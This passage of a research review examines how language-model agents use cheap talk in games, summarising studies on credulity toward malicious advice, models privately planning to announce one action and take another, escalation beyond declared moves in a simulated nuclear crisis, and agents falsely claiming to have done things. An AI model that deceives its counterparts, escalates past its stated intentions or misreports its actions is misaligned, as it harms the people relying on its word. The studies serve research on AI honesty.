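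After one model was trained to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides together ended up with less than before training. In one example, the trained model's messages were almost the same bland pleasantries as before, but its offers went past the other side's limit. A monitor that read only the words might have missed the change. These results come from one small model with its intermediate reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect could be very different in a larger model.

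### Whether receivers act on messages

A message matters in a crisis only if the receiver acts on it. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models act on each other's messages, using GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Two copies of a model exchanged messages and then played the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma or one of two related games. Both knew the payoffs, but neither could see whether the other had been assigned a cooperative or selfish personality. In some versions, a message had to be ten numbers with no agreed meaning.

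The researchers asked whether an agent's choice depended on the most common number in the message it had received. They tested each combination of model, game, personalities and number format separately:

| Source of the numbers in single-round games | Combinations where choices depended on the message |
|---|---|
| Agents told to send a message | 21 of 60 |
| Agents told only to produce random numbers | 23 of 57 |
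| A random number generator | 0 of 53 |

Chance alone would produce about three positive results in each row. The contrast remained when Buscemi and colleagues used the average number instead of the most common one. Receivers' choices therefore followed something in other agents' numbers, even when nobody had asked those agents to communicate.

This association doesn't prove that the message caused the choice. The second agent read the first agent's message before writing its own, so that opening message might explain both the reply and the first agent's choice. The numbers also didn't work as a code. In the stag hunt, hunting together was worth 4 to each player. In 18 runs, a cooperative GPT-4o agent sent a row of 4s and its selfish partner sent a row of 3s. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of those runs and not in the other nine.

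Messages in ordinary English had no consistent effect on cooperation either. In the stag hunt, they reduced cooperation between a cooperative and a selfish DeepSeek-V3 agent to 37%, compared with 88% in the other conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, they raised cooperation between two selfish GPT-4o agents from zero to 14%. In the same game, even random noise reduced cooperation between two cooperative Mistral Large agents from 95% to 59%. One model's response to a kind of message therefore poorly predicts another model's response.

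### How credulous are models?

Models can allow for a source's motives when the prompt states them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave models product recommendations from people who varied in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to earn. The judgements of four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correlated at 0.79 to 0.91 with a Bayesian model of how much a listener should believe such a speaker. But when three of the models judged 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2. A reminder to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was only 0.31.

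Those models are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, pick the best offer among online listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5, which had the right answer and a hidden instruction either to help or to mislead, sent them suggestions.

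Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice cut it to about 31%. Models that did well on their own were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. The study used only 24 tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough, but the average drop is too large to dismiss as chance.

The models could often identify bad advice. When the researchers asked them to rate the suggested action from -1 to 1, the average was -0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trusted the adviser without first evaluating the suggestion. They suspect that training models to satisfy users may have encouraged this.

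A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the roughly 41 percentage points lost. A more elaborate remedy recovered 36. It asks a model, in separate requests, to identify the suggested action, to rate that action without seeing the adviser's argument, and to choose an action independently. A formula similar to Bayes' rule then updates an estimate of how useful the adviser is, and the system follows the advice only if that estimate is high enough relative to the model's own ability. With a helpful adviser, though, both remedies lowered success by 16 to 17 points, about as much as the advice had raised it.

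*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also give too little weight to what others report. A model had to guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from, partly from another participant's report. The report was true 80% of the time, but the model was not told this and had to estimate it. Suppose, with numbers that may differ from the paper's, that 80% of the chips in the first urn are red and 20% in the second. A report of a red chip should then roughly double the odds that the chip came from the first urn (0.68 / 0.32 = 2.1), but a model that treats the report as worthless would leave the odds unchanged.

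Models treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the reporter, 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy, and 77% when it described the boy as Black. Arnold and colleagues attribute the higher rate for the Black boy to training that discourages models from using protected attributes such as race. A general warning that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the rate at which models discarded them. In a crisis, a warning about bluffs could lead a receiver to ignore sincere threats as well.

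Feedback worked better than warnings. Over twelve rounds in which models learned whether each report had been true, the racial gap in trust almost disappeared in four of the five model configurations. Records of past behaviour may also have helped the buyers in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulated used-car market where buyers could see sellers' ratings. Deceptive sellers took less than 5% of the revenue when they made up three of the twelve sellers, and 10% to 17% when they made up nine. But buyers also made fewer bids as fraud spread, about six per period instead of ten.

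Poor reasoning about probability probably doesn't fully explain models' credulity. In Chu and Huang's *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), the prompt stated how often a partner made mistakes and the loss from each choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 97% of 324 scenarios, although six other models did worse. The partners had no motive to deceive, however. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but gave too little weight to weak evidence that arrived late and contradicted their earlier conclusions. In a crisis, that could make an early impression of an opponent hard to correct.

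### Stated payoffs and missing threats

Most of these experiments make the strategic problem unusually clear. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, the prompt gave the sender its exact bias, so the sender could add it to the truth in one step of arithmetic. An agent acting for a government would have to infer how much its interests differed from the listener's. *Under the Influence* hid the malicious adviser's aim, which is closer to what a receiver faces in a real dispute, and the models did badly.

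The biases in *Truthful AI Advisors* were also small. The largest was about half the level at which babbling is the only equilibrium, so the benchmark doesn't show whether models would still reveal the truth if they were defending the island.

The bargaining game has that stronger conflict of interest, but agreement is easy to reach. A price of $2.10 for the rice was always acceptable to both sides, whatever their private limits. The models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of cases under every information condition, but this doesn't show that their messages overcame the problem of private information. The worst either side could do was refuse to trade, which left both with nothing. None of the senders in these experiments had to persuade a receiver that it would start a costly fight.

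## Language models announcing an action and then choosing one

An agent's announcement of its next move is easier to check than a seller's claim about the lowest price it would accept. The seller may never have to reveal the true figure, but anyone who sees both the announcement and the move can compare them. The difference between what an agent announces and what it does is its signal-action gap. Researchers have measured this gap for language models in simple games with stated payoffs and in a simulated nuclear crisis.

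### Announcements that the models did not make

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six standard single-round games with three to five players. In one game, fishermen share a lake and each catches up to five fish, but if the total exceeds three per player, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. In another, diners split the bill equally, so an expensive dish costs the person who orders it only a fraction of its price. The researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked what it would actually do. On average, the models departed from their own announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

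However, the researchers assigned these announcements to the models, using every relevant combination so that all nine faced the same choices. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it provides little evidence about whether a model keeps promises it chose to make.

A sensible agent would never have made some of these promises. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the model announces a catch of 2 fish and two other fishermen announce 4 each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is 10, one more than the lake can sustain, and they all get nothing. If the model catches 1 fish instead, it earns 1 and the others each keep their 4. The researchers count this as a broken promise.

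The rate of broken announcements also depends on the game's payoffs and on which announcements are assigned. In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool. The pool grows by half and is then shared equally. Each token returns at most half a token to the player who gave it, so a player that cares only about its own payoff gives nothing. Each number from 0 to 5 was assigned as an announcement equally often, so this player would break five out of six announcements, or 83%. In the diners' game, the same player would always order the expensive dish and break half of its announcements. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both had exactly these rates at every group size.

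Those two models behaved as if the announcements did not exist, as cheap-talk theory predicts for a self-interested player whose promise is not self-committing. Qwen3-30B, by contrast, never broke an announcement in the public goods game, although keeping a promise to give all five tokens lowered its payoff by at least 2.5. Either a strong aversion to lying or a habit of repeating the number in the prompt would explain this.

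When the models could gain by breaking an announcement, they did so 73% of the time if it would not harm the group and 38% of the time if it would.

Shi and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements. About half of the explanations never mentioned the announcement, from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoffs than deliberate deception. This evidence is weak, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and the models had no memory of making a promise. In one printed example, the model argues for catching 0 fish, as it had announced, but the recorded action is 5, so some explanations may not belong to the choices they accompany.

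### Promises over ten rounds

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement after hearing those of the agents before it, and then chose its action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others. The table shows how often agents acted against their announcements when all five were copies of one model.

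| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners splitting a bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| A bar that is fun only if under half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishermen sharing a lake | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| One player must volunteer | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Reward depends on the lowest effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude broke its word between 0% and 62% of the time and Llama between 10% and 99%, so a single rate for each model would mean very little.

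Claude's perfect record comes from the game in which each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. An announcement of 5 is self-committing here, because an agent that expects the others to choose 5 does best by choosing 5 too. The Claude agents always chose 5 and earned the maximum of 5 each. Theory doesn't guarantee this outcome, because every common level of effort is an equilibrium. GPT-5.2 agents had the same opportunity to talk but earned only 0.62 on average.

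The diners face the opposite incentive. With five of them, everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each earns 3.8 more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do. GPT-5.2 agents nearly always announced the cheap dish and always ordered the expensive one. Llama agents nearly always announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they earned almost 3 each. The two groups broke their word equally often but in opposite directions. Within each group, nearly every agent made the same announcement in every round, so the announcements conveyed almost no information, as in a pooling equilibrium. Theory doesn't explain why the Llama agents then ordered the cheap dish when the expensive one would have earned each of them 3.8 more.

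Promises did harm in the game that needs a volunteer. A volunteer earns 0 and the others earn 1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5. An agent should stay out only if it is more than five-sixths sure that somebody else will volunteer. In the first round, 98% of Llama agents and 60% of Claude agents announced that they would volunteer, but no agent did in any of the 20 trials for each model, so every agent lost 5. The agents may have relied on each other's promises while breaking their own.

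Experience made some agents more honest. In the public goods game, nearly all GPT-5.2 and Claude agents broke their announcements in the first round, but fewer than one in ten did in the last. An agent can build a perfect reputation for honesty without cooperating, as long as it announces that it will not cooperate. Judging from their payoffs, GPT-5.2 agents ended up contributing almost nothing and saying so, while Claude agents ended up giving about two of their five tokens.

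Where agents broke their word most often, they had already planned more than 90% of the breaks in private. An agent might write, for example, that it would announce the cheap dish to gain trust and then order the expensive one. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. In the volunteer game, less than 5% of GPT-5.2's breaks matched a plan to mislead, so it seems mostly to have changed its choice after receiving the others' messages.

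### When different models share a table

Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. One Llama agent that spoke first among four GPT-5.2 diners earned 0.82 per round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they averaged 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted for all ten.

Their explanation is that Llama treated announcements as commitments and adjusted its own order to match, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk. If so, agents from different developers can't assume that a promise means the same thing to all of them.

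The payoffs have a simpler explanation. They are what one would expect if the other four models always ordered the expensive dish, while Llama ordered the cheap one in about half of its rounds with Claude and three in ten with GPT-5.2. But Llama agents also ordered the cheap dish when playing each other, even though nearly all of them had announced the expensive one. An agent that took announcements as binding would have expected expensive orders in those rounds. Llama may have been inclined to cooperate whatever the others said.

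Neither account easily explains another result. In the bill-splitting game, two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 4.38 on average, 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents. In other games, the gaps were often small or favoured a different model. The safer conclusion is that results from single-model groups don't predict what happens in mixed groups.

### Steadier play

Cheap talk may also make an agent's behaviour more regular. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of models play ten rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Some pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before each round, and others exchanged none. The models were Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Each had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

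Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. An agent choosing at random with fixed odds would switch at most half the time, so the 63.8% suggests a pattern. Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents alternated between the two actions every round, even where one action was always better. Messages stopped this, cutting switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 73 for Granite. They cut it by only 14 points for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, messages made play less steady.

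An agent can play steadily and still be dishonest. The GPT-5.2 diners never changed their order in ten rounds, yet they broke their word 97% of the time. An agent that truthfully announced a different action each round would be entirely credible but would get the worst possible score for steadiness. Lorè and colleagues measured whether an agent repeated its last action, not whether it did what its message said.

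Part of the effect didn't depend on the messages' content. When the researchers held the history of play fixed and replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated text, the text reduced Falcon's expected switching by 4.8 points, slightly more than the real message did. In Qwen, the real message reduced it by 12.9 points and the unrelated text by 7.4. Text that makes an agent's behavior more regular may help others predict it, even if the text reveals nothing about the agent's intentions.

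Messages also made pairs 26 to 30 percentage points more likely to settle on the action that was best for both if both chose it, which in the prisoner's dilemma means cooperating. A promise to cooperate is not self-committing if that game is played only once. But the agents played repeatedly without knowing when the game would end, and cooperation can be rational in such games, so the result doesn't contradict the theory.

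### A simulated nuclear crisis

Unlike these games, the one in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) resembles a confrontation between armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

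In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, declared what it intended to do, and then chose an action from a list of 30. The list ran from complete surrender, through diplomatic pressure and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne scored the actions from -95 to 1,000 but gave the models only verbal descriptions of them.

Both sides moved at once, and each saw the other's declaration only in the following turn, next to the action the other had taken. A declaration therefore could not influence the opponent's move in the same turn, although Payne at one point describes the declarations as a channel of communication within the turn. Declarations could only add to a record that the opponent would consult later. This makes the game closer to Sartori's theory of reputation than to a crisis in which one side warns the other and waits for an answer.

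| Model | Action matched declaration | Action more aggressive | Action less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |

In line with this difference, opponents rated the recent declarations of GPT-5.2 and Claude "highly credible" about half the time, but Gemini's only 21% of the time.

### Honest at low stakes, overshooting at high stakes

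Payne claims that Claude built up trust when little was at stake and then exploited it. When Claude's action scored below 200, it matched the declaration 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, where the moves are nuclear, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had declared, as were 60% of those above 500. In one game against GPT-5.2, Claude declared that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward and instead threatened the enemy's cities.

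Payne's measure exaggerates this pattern. In the overall match rates, an action matches a declaration if the two are within 50 points of each other. All the conventional moves score between 3 and 100, so a leader who announced large military exercises (40) and then struck deep inside enemy territory (90) would count as honest. Most neighbouring nuclear moves are more than 50 points apart, so overshooting by a single step usually counts as a mismatch. If the breakdown by level uses the same tolerance, Claude would appear less honest at the nuclear threshold even if its habits never changed.

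Sorting the results by action adds to the problem. Suppose an agent announces a nuclear strike but does something mild, and later announces something mild but carries out a strike. The first case is grouped with the mild actions and the second with the aggressive ones. Overshooting will therefore be concentrated among the most aggressive actions, even if the agent errs equally in both directions. Claude exceeded its declarations more often than it fell short of them, but the overall difference was only about seven percentage points.

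The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear move, the computer had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only that side knew it was an accident, so a leader who had announced its move honestly could appear to have lied.

Accidents were too rare to hide deliberate overshooting for long. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Payne's, that an opponent is equally likely to be honest or to be a deceiver who deliberately overshoots in 60% of its nuclear moves, and that 10% of nuclear moves go wrong by accident. One overshoot should lower the probability that the opponent is honest from 50% to about 14%, and a second to about 2%. Yet Payne found that Claude's opponents failed to adapt, even though their prompts listed its last five declarations and actions. People in laboratory games are also too trusting.

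Claude threatened the enemy's cities in turn 40, the last turn the rules allowed. Reputation theory predicts that honesty will fail then, because no later turns remain, but one example cannot show that Claude reasoned this way.

### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline except the limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Against Claude, it lost three open-ended games and won three with a deadline. Its typical peak escalation also rose with a deadline, from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final nuclear warning).

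In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and then acted with restraint, and its opponents took advantage. This fits the theory in one respect, since a defender that lets a challenger see that it will yield can expect to lose the island. But the theory doesn't predict that a weak player would announce its weakness. Opponents saw each declaration only after the action, so GPT-5.2's actions would have revealed its weakness anyway.

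The most dramatic reversal came in a game against Gemini. In turn 18, GPT-5.2 threatened a nuclear attack but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 habitually threatened more than it carried out, and predicted another conventional move. In turn 19, the game recorded an all-out nuclear attack by GPT-5.2. Payne presents this as a model exploiting its reputation for restraint.

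His account of what GPT-5.2 chose is inconsistent. In the main text, he writes that it chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, scored at 725, and that an accident turned this into an all-out attack, scored at 1,000. In a second game, it chose a final warning, and an accident again turned this into an all-out attack. But in three footnotes, he writes that GPT-5.2 itself chose the all-out attack. The main text is more likely to be right, because GPT-5.2 described its plan in turn 19 as "strictly limited to military targets", and 1,000 is exactly three steps above 725, the largest jump an accident could cause.

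If so, this was not a lie. GPT-5.2 had declared a move scored at 725 that turn, and its choice matched that declaration. Its behaviour in earlier turns misled Gemini, which could not see the declaration in time.

The effect of deadlines is also uncertain. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, but none of the four open-ended ones. If the wins had fallen at random, this would happen about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. One prompt stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another told the leader that defeat meant the end of the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. A model that follows instructions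 might escalate after reading those prompts even without a deadline.

### Credibility and the speed of conflict

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it. The evidence consists of the three games in which a model played itself:

| Game | Credibility on each side | First nuclear move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | high | turn 4 | 7 turns |
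| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | high | turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | low | turn 1 | 9 turns |

Only the first of these games supports the claim. The two GPT-5.2 players were equally credible, yet their game lasted the full 40 turns and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The two Gemini players distrusted each other and made a nuclear move sooner than anyone else. The three games also used different scenarios. On this evidence, the choice of model mattered more than the credibility of its declarations.

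The idea behind the claim is still sound, because a credible threat can provoke its target into attacking first, as in Trager's model. But the simulation doesn't test this idea.

### What the simulation rewarded

Researchers have argued for some time about whether simulated crises reveal anything general about language models. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, but their choices also depended heavily on how the scenario described the situation. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones have also replaced the ones Payne tested, but it is still unclear what the scenario contributes to the results.

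The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference between the two actions was larger. A large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession lost ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The models did not see the scores, but they could see the territory change. It is therefore less surprising than Payne suggests that no model chose one of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

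The rules also make the results on threats hard to interpret. After a nuclear move, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25% of the time, which Payne takes as a sign that nuclear threats rarely deterred. But a threat to destroy cities was one of the actions on the list, and it gained territory whether or not the opponent believed it. Until a player had used a nuclear weapon, the game scored such a threat as a weaker one, which still outscored every conventional move. Because the threat gained territory directly, it was neither cheap talk nor a costly signal. A player might make it for the territory alone, and the opponent's best reply might be to match it even if it were sincere.

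Some of the models' apparent personalities also came from the prompts. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it described its own unpredictability as a strategic tool. The prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and his style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated when it explained itself.

Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that the same prompts produced very different behaviour from different models. This is good evidence that behaviour depends on the model. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2's or Claude's actions would match its announcements to the same degree in a crisis where backing down could be advantageous. With only 14 games per model, including games against itself, even the differences between the models are provisional.

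## What can make a message-only agent believable

The models in the simulated nuclear crisis chose their own military actions, but a message-only agent cannot spend resources, move forces or bind its own later actions. Suppose the island's defender lets such an agent do the talking but makes every other decision itself. The agent tells the challenger, "We will fight if you come." This is cheap talk, just as it would be if the defender had said it, so the challenger needs some reason besides the message itself to believe it.

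### Costs that somebody else has to pay

In the island example, a sunk cost of between 0.4 and 0.8 separated the two types of defender, but the agent has nothing to spend. Its computing time costs far too little to separate them, and costs both types the same. The defender would have to pay and the challenger would have to see the payment, which the agent could only point to.

Tied hands raise the same problem. A penalty of just over 0.1 for breaking a pledge was enough to make even an irresolute defender fight, but the agent can't be voted out of office. The penalty must fall on the defender, which may find it easier to disown a statement by software than one by its prime minister. A deposit would fix this. Suppose the defender gives 0.15 to a third party, which keeps the money only if the defender yields. Yielding is then worth -0.15 to an irresolute defender and fighting -0.1, so it fights.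 The challenger then relies on the deposit and the third party, and the agent's wording hardly matters.

Researchers have given language-model agents outside commitments of this kind. In *CoopEval* (2026), agents propose contracts, or mediators that can act for them, and vote on which proposal to adopt. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiate for up to eight turns before play begins, and another model turns their agreement into a structured contract. The agents need contracts because a non-binding deal leaves each of them free to defect later. Companies already make conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, which bind each side only if the other is bound too, and sellers' promises to match a competitor's price. Courts can enforce such promises, but states in a crisis usually have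 no court to enforce theirs.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" may have no way of running again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or running environment can carry out. They sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about how they ran, 45.9% of their replies failed. The models made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7%.

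The exact failure rate is uncertain. About half of the requests came from templates, and the failure rate was 26% on requests taken from voice-assistant commands. The automatic checker also flagged some harmless replies, and correcting for this gives a lower bound of 31.5% for the main result. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol had a failure rate of only 4.4%, mostly because it admitted what it could not do, but it also served as the judge.

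Telling the smaller models how they ran cut their failure rate to 25.0% when they had no tools. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, because they still sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. Having the checker flag bad replies for the model to rewrite worked better, lowering the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler.

One of Tang and colleagues' categories closely fits the island case. A promise such as "A colleague will call you back" is empty if the agent has no way to get a colleague to call. "We will fight" is also a promise about what somebody else will do, and it commits nobody unless the defender has authorised the threat and means to honour it. But an empty commitment is easier to detect than a bluff, because anyone who knows the agent's tools and permissions can identify it without guessing at motives.

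### Reputation and identity

A speaker can build a reputation for honesty only if others can recognise it later. In the earlier calculation, challengers that discovered half of all bluffs had to ignore a bluffer for at least four disputes to deter bluffing.

Now suppose that before each later dispute there is a 25% chance that the defender replaces its agent and challengers fail to connect the new agent with the old one's record. Even challengers who never forgive a bluff will then ignore the defender for only three disputes on average. Being believed is worth 0.24 per dispute, so the expected penalty is 0.5 × 3 × 0.24 = 0.36. This is less than the 0.4 gained from a successful bluff, so the defender does better by bluffing. A defender that can swap agents whenever it likes escapes the penalty. Challengers could distrust every new agent, but that would also penalize honest ones.

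Copying a model makes it unclear whose reputation is at stake. If a thousand clients use copies of one model, a lie by one copy may be evidence about the model or only about that client's instructions. For a threat of war, the defender's record is the most relevant, because the defender decides whether to fight.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested reputation under favourable conditions. In each of 20 games, five agents negotiated the terms of a new project, and a deal needed four votes to pass. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Each game had at least one deal that all four honest agents could accept, and their votes were enough to pass it. The agents kept the same identities throughout and carried forward a trust score for each of the others, but no transcripts.

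The agents quickly identified the saboteur. By the fifth game of the main version, they trusted it less than every other party in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, compared with 25% by chance. But the trust scores alone did not significantly raise the number of deals. Agents using Grok 4.1 Fast improved only when the prompt also explained how to use trust when making proposals and voting. In the version with fewer hard bargainers, their agreement rate rose from 45.5% without trust scores to as much as 68.5%. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whom to trust more accurately but benefited less from it.

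To test whether the instructions had improved the scores or only how the agents used them, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok agents the scores they had formed without instructions and then added the instructions. In the same version of the game, agreement rose by between 16.5 and 30.5 percentage points. The original scores were therefore good enough to show whom to distrust, but the agents had not acted on them. Judging by their written reasoning, some rejected acceptable deals from trusted partners in the hope of better ones, and others assumed that the saboteur's opposition had already doomed the deal.

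This is weaker support for trusting words than the detection rates suggest. The agents could judge the saboteur by its votes as well as its messages. It also wanted to block a deal in every game, so its past behavior was a good guide to what it would do next. A sender that told the truth about small matters and saved its lies for a major crisis would have earned a high score.

### A reluctance to lie

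In the island example, a lying cost of just over 0.4 stopped irresolute defenders from bluffing. A developer might try to train a similar reluctance into an agent, but the challenger would have to know that the reluctance existed and would hold when the stakes were high. The record so far offers little assurance of this, since in the ten-round games described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its announcements in one game and broke most of them in another.

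Even a perfectly honest agent may not be enough, because a defender that wants to bluff can lie to its own agent. If it tells the agent that it will fight, the agent will sincerely repeat the falsehood. Any penalty for lying applies only to the agent, which believes what it says, so the defender can bluff without penalty. An honest agent therefore makes the claim more credible only if the agent has seen evidence of the defender's resolve that the defender could not easily fake.

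Giving an agent a disposition also doesn't prove to others that it has one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) studies agents that face threats. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob could make his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, which wouldn't harm Bob if she did it. In tests on 101 scenarios, fine-tuning the model or splitting the task into three requests made it treat the two threats alike far more reliably than a simple instruction did. But the scheme works only if Alice believes the agent has this goal, and making the agent more consistent does not by itself convince her.

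Alice could test a copy of the agent, but testing deters bad behaviour only if the agent cannot tell a test from the real situation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that an agent can pass every test and behave differently on any input outside the test set.

### Checking the claims

Checking a claim is more promising, because it does not depend on the agent's character. Suppose the challenger exposes a false claim of resolve before it moves with probability v, and that exposure costs the irresolute defender a penalty F. An undetected bluff brings the defender 0.4. An exposed one brings the challenger to the island and leaves the defender with -F. If unexposed claims always keep the challenger away, bluffing stops paying when

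(1 - v) × 0.4 - v × F ≤ 0

which means that the penalty must be at least 0.4(1 - v)/v.

| Chance of exposure | Smallest penalty that stops bluffing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.1 |

When exposure is unlikely, only a large penalty will deter bluffing. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the penalty must be nine times what the island is worth to the irresolute defender. Again the agent has nothing that valuable to lose, so the defender would have to put something of that value at risk. A smaller penalty achieves little. If it is 0.4 and the chance of exposure is still 10%, irresolute defenders bluff almost half the time, and an unexposed claim keeps the challenger away only one time in nine.

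Frequent checks can deter the challenger even without a penalty, because a claim that survives a check is better evidence. If every irresolute defender bluffs, the challenger's belief after an unexposed claim is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 - v))

This reaches 0.5 when v is 4/7, or about 57%. But mistaken checks are a danger when penalties are large. With a penalty of 3.6, wrongly judging 5% of true claims to be false would lower a resolute defender's payoff by 0.22 on average.

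A challenger can't check directly whether a government would fight. It may be able to confirm that supplies have arrived or that a parliament has voted the money, and then has to infer the rest. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies a game with a similar mix of checkable and uncheckable facts. A sender knows 12 or 24 facts about, for example, a used car, and the receiver can check only half of them. The receiver can check the car's service record but not its future reliability, which is correlated with that record. The sender chooses which facts to state and pays for each claim. The receiver can make two to four checks when there are 12 facts and three to eight when there are 24. It pays for each check, some of which are unreliable, and then estimates every fact. The receiver earns more for accuracy, while the sender gains from accurate estimates of some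 facts and high estimates of others. If a fully reliable check contradicts the sender, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round.

Five models played both roles in stories about job applications, medical insurance claims and used cars. The two columns on false claims in the smaller game's results table measure how far claims were from the truth, weighted by importance. A value of 0 means the sender told no lies.

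| Model | Sender's score | False claims, checkable facts | False claims, uncheckable facts | Receiver's accuracy | Receiver's spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

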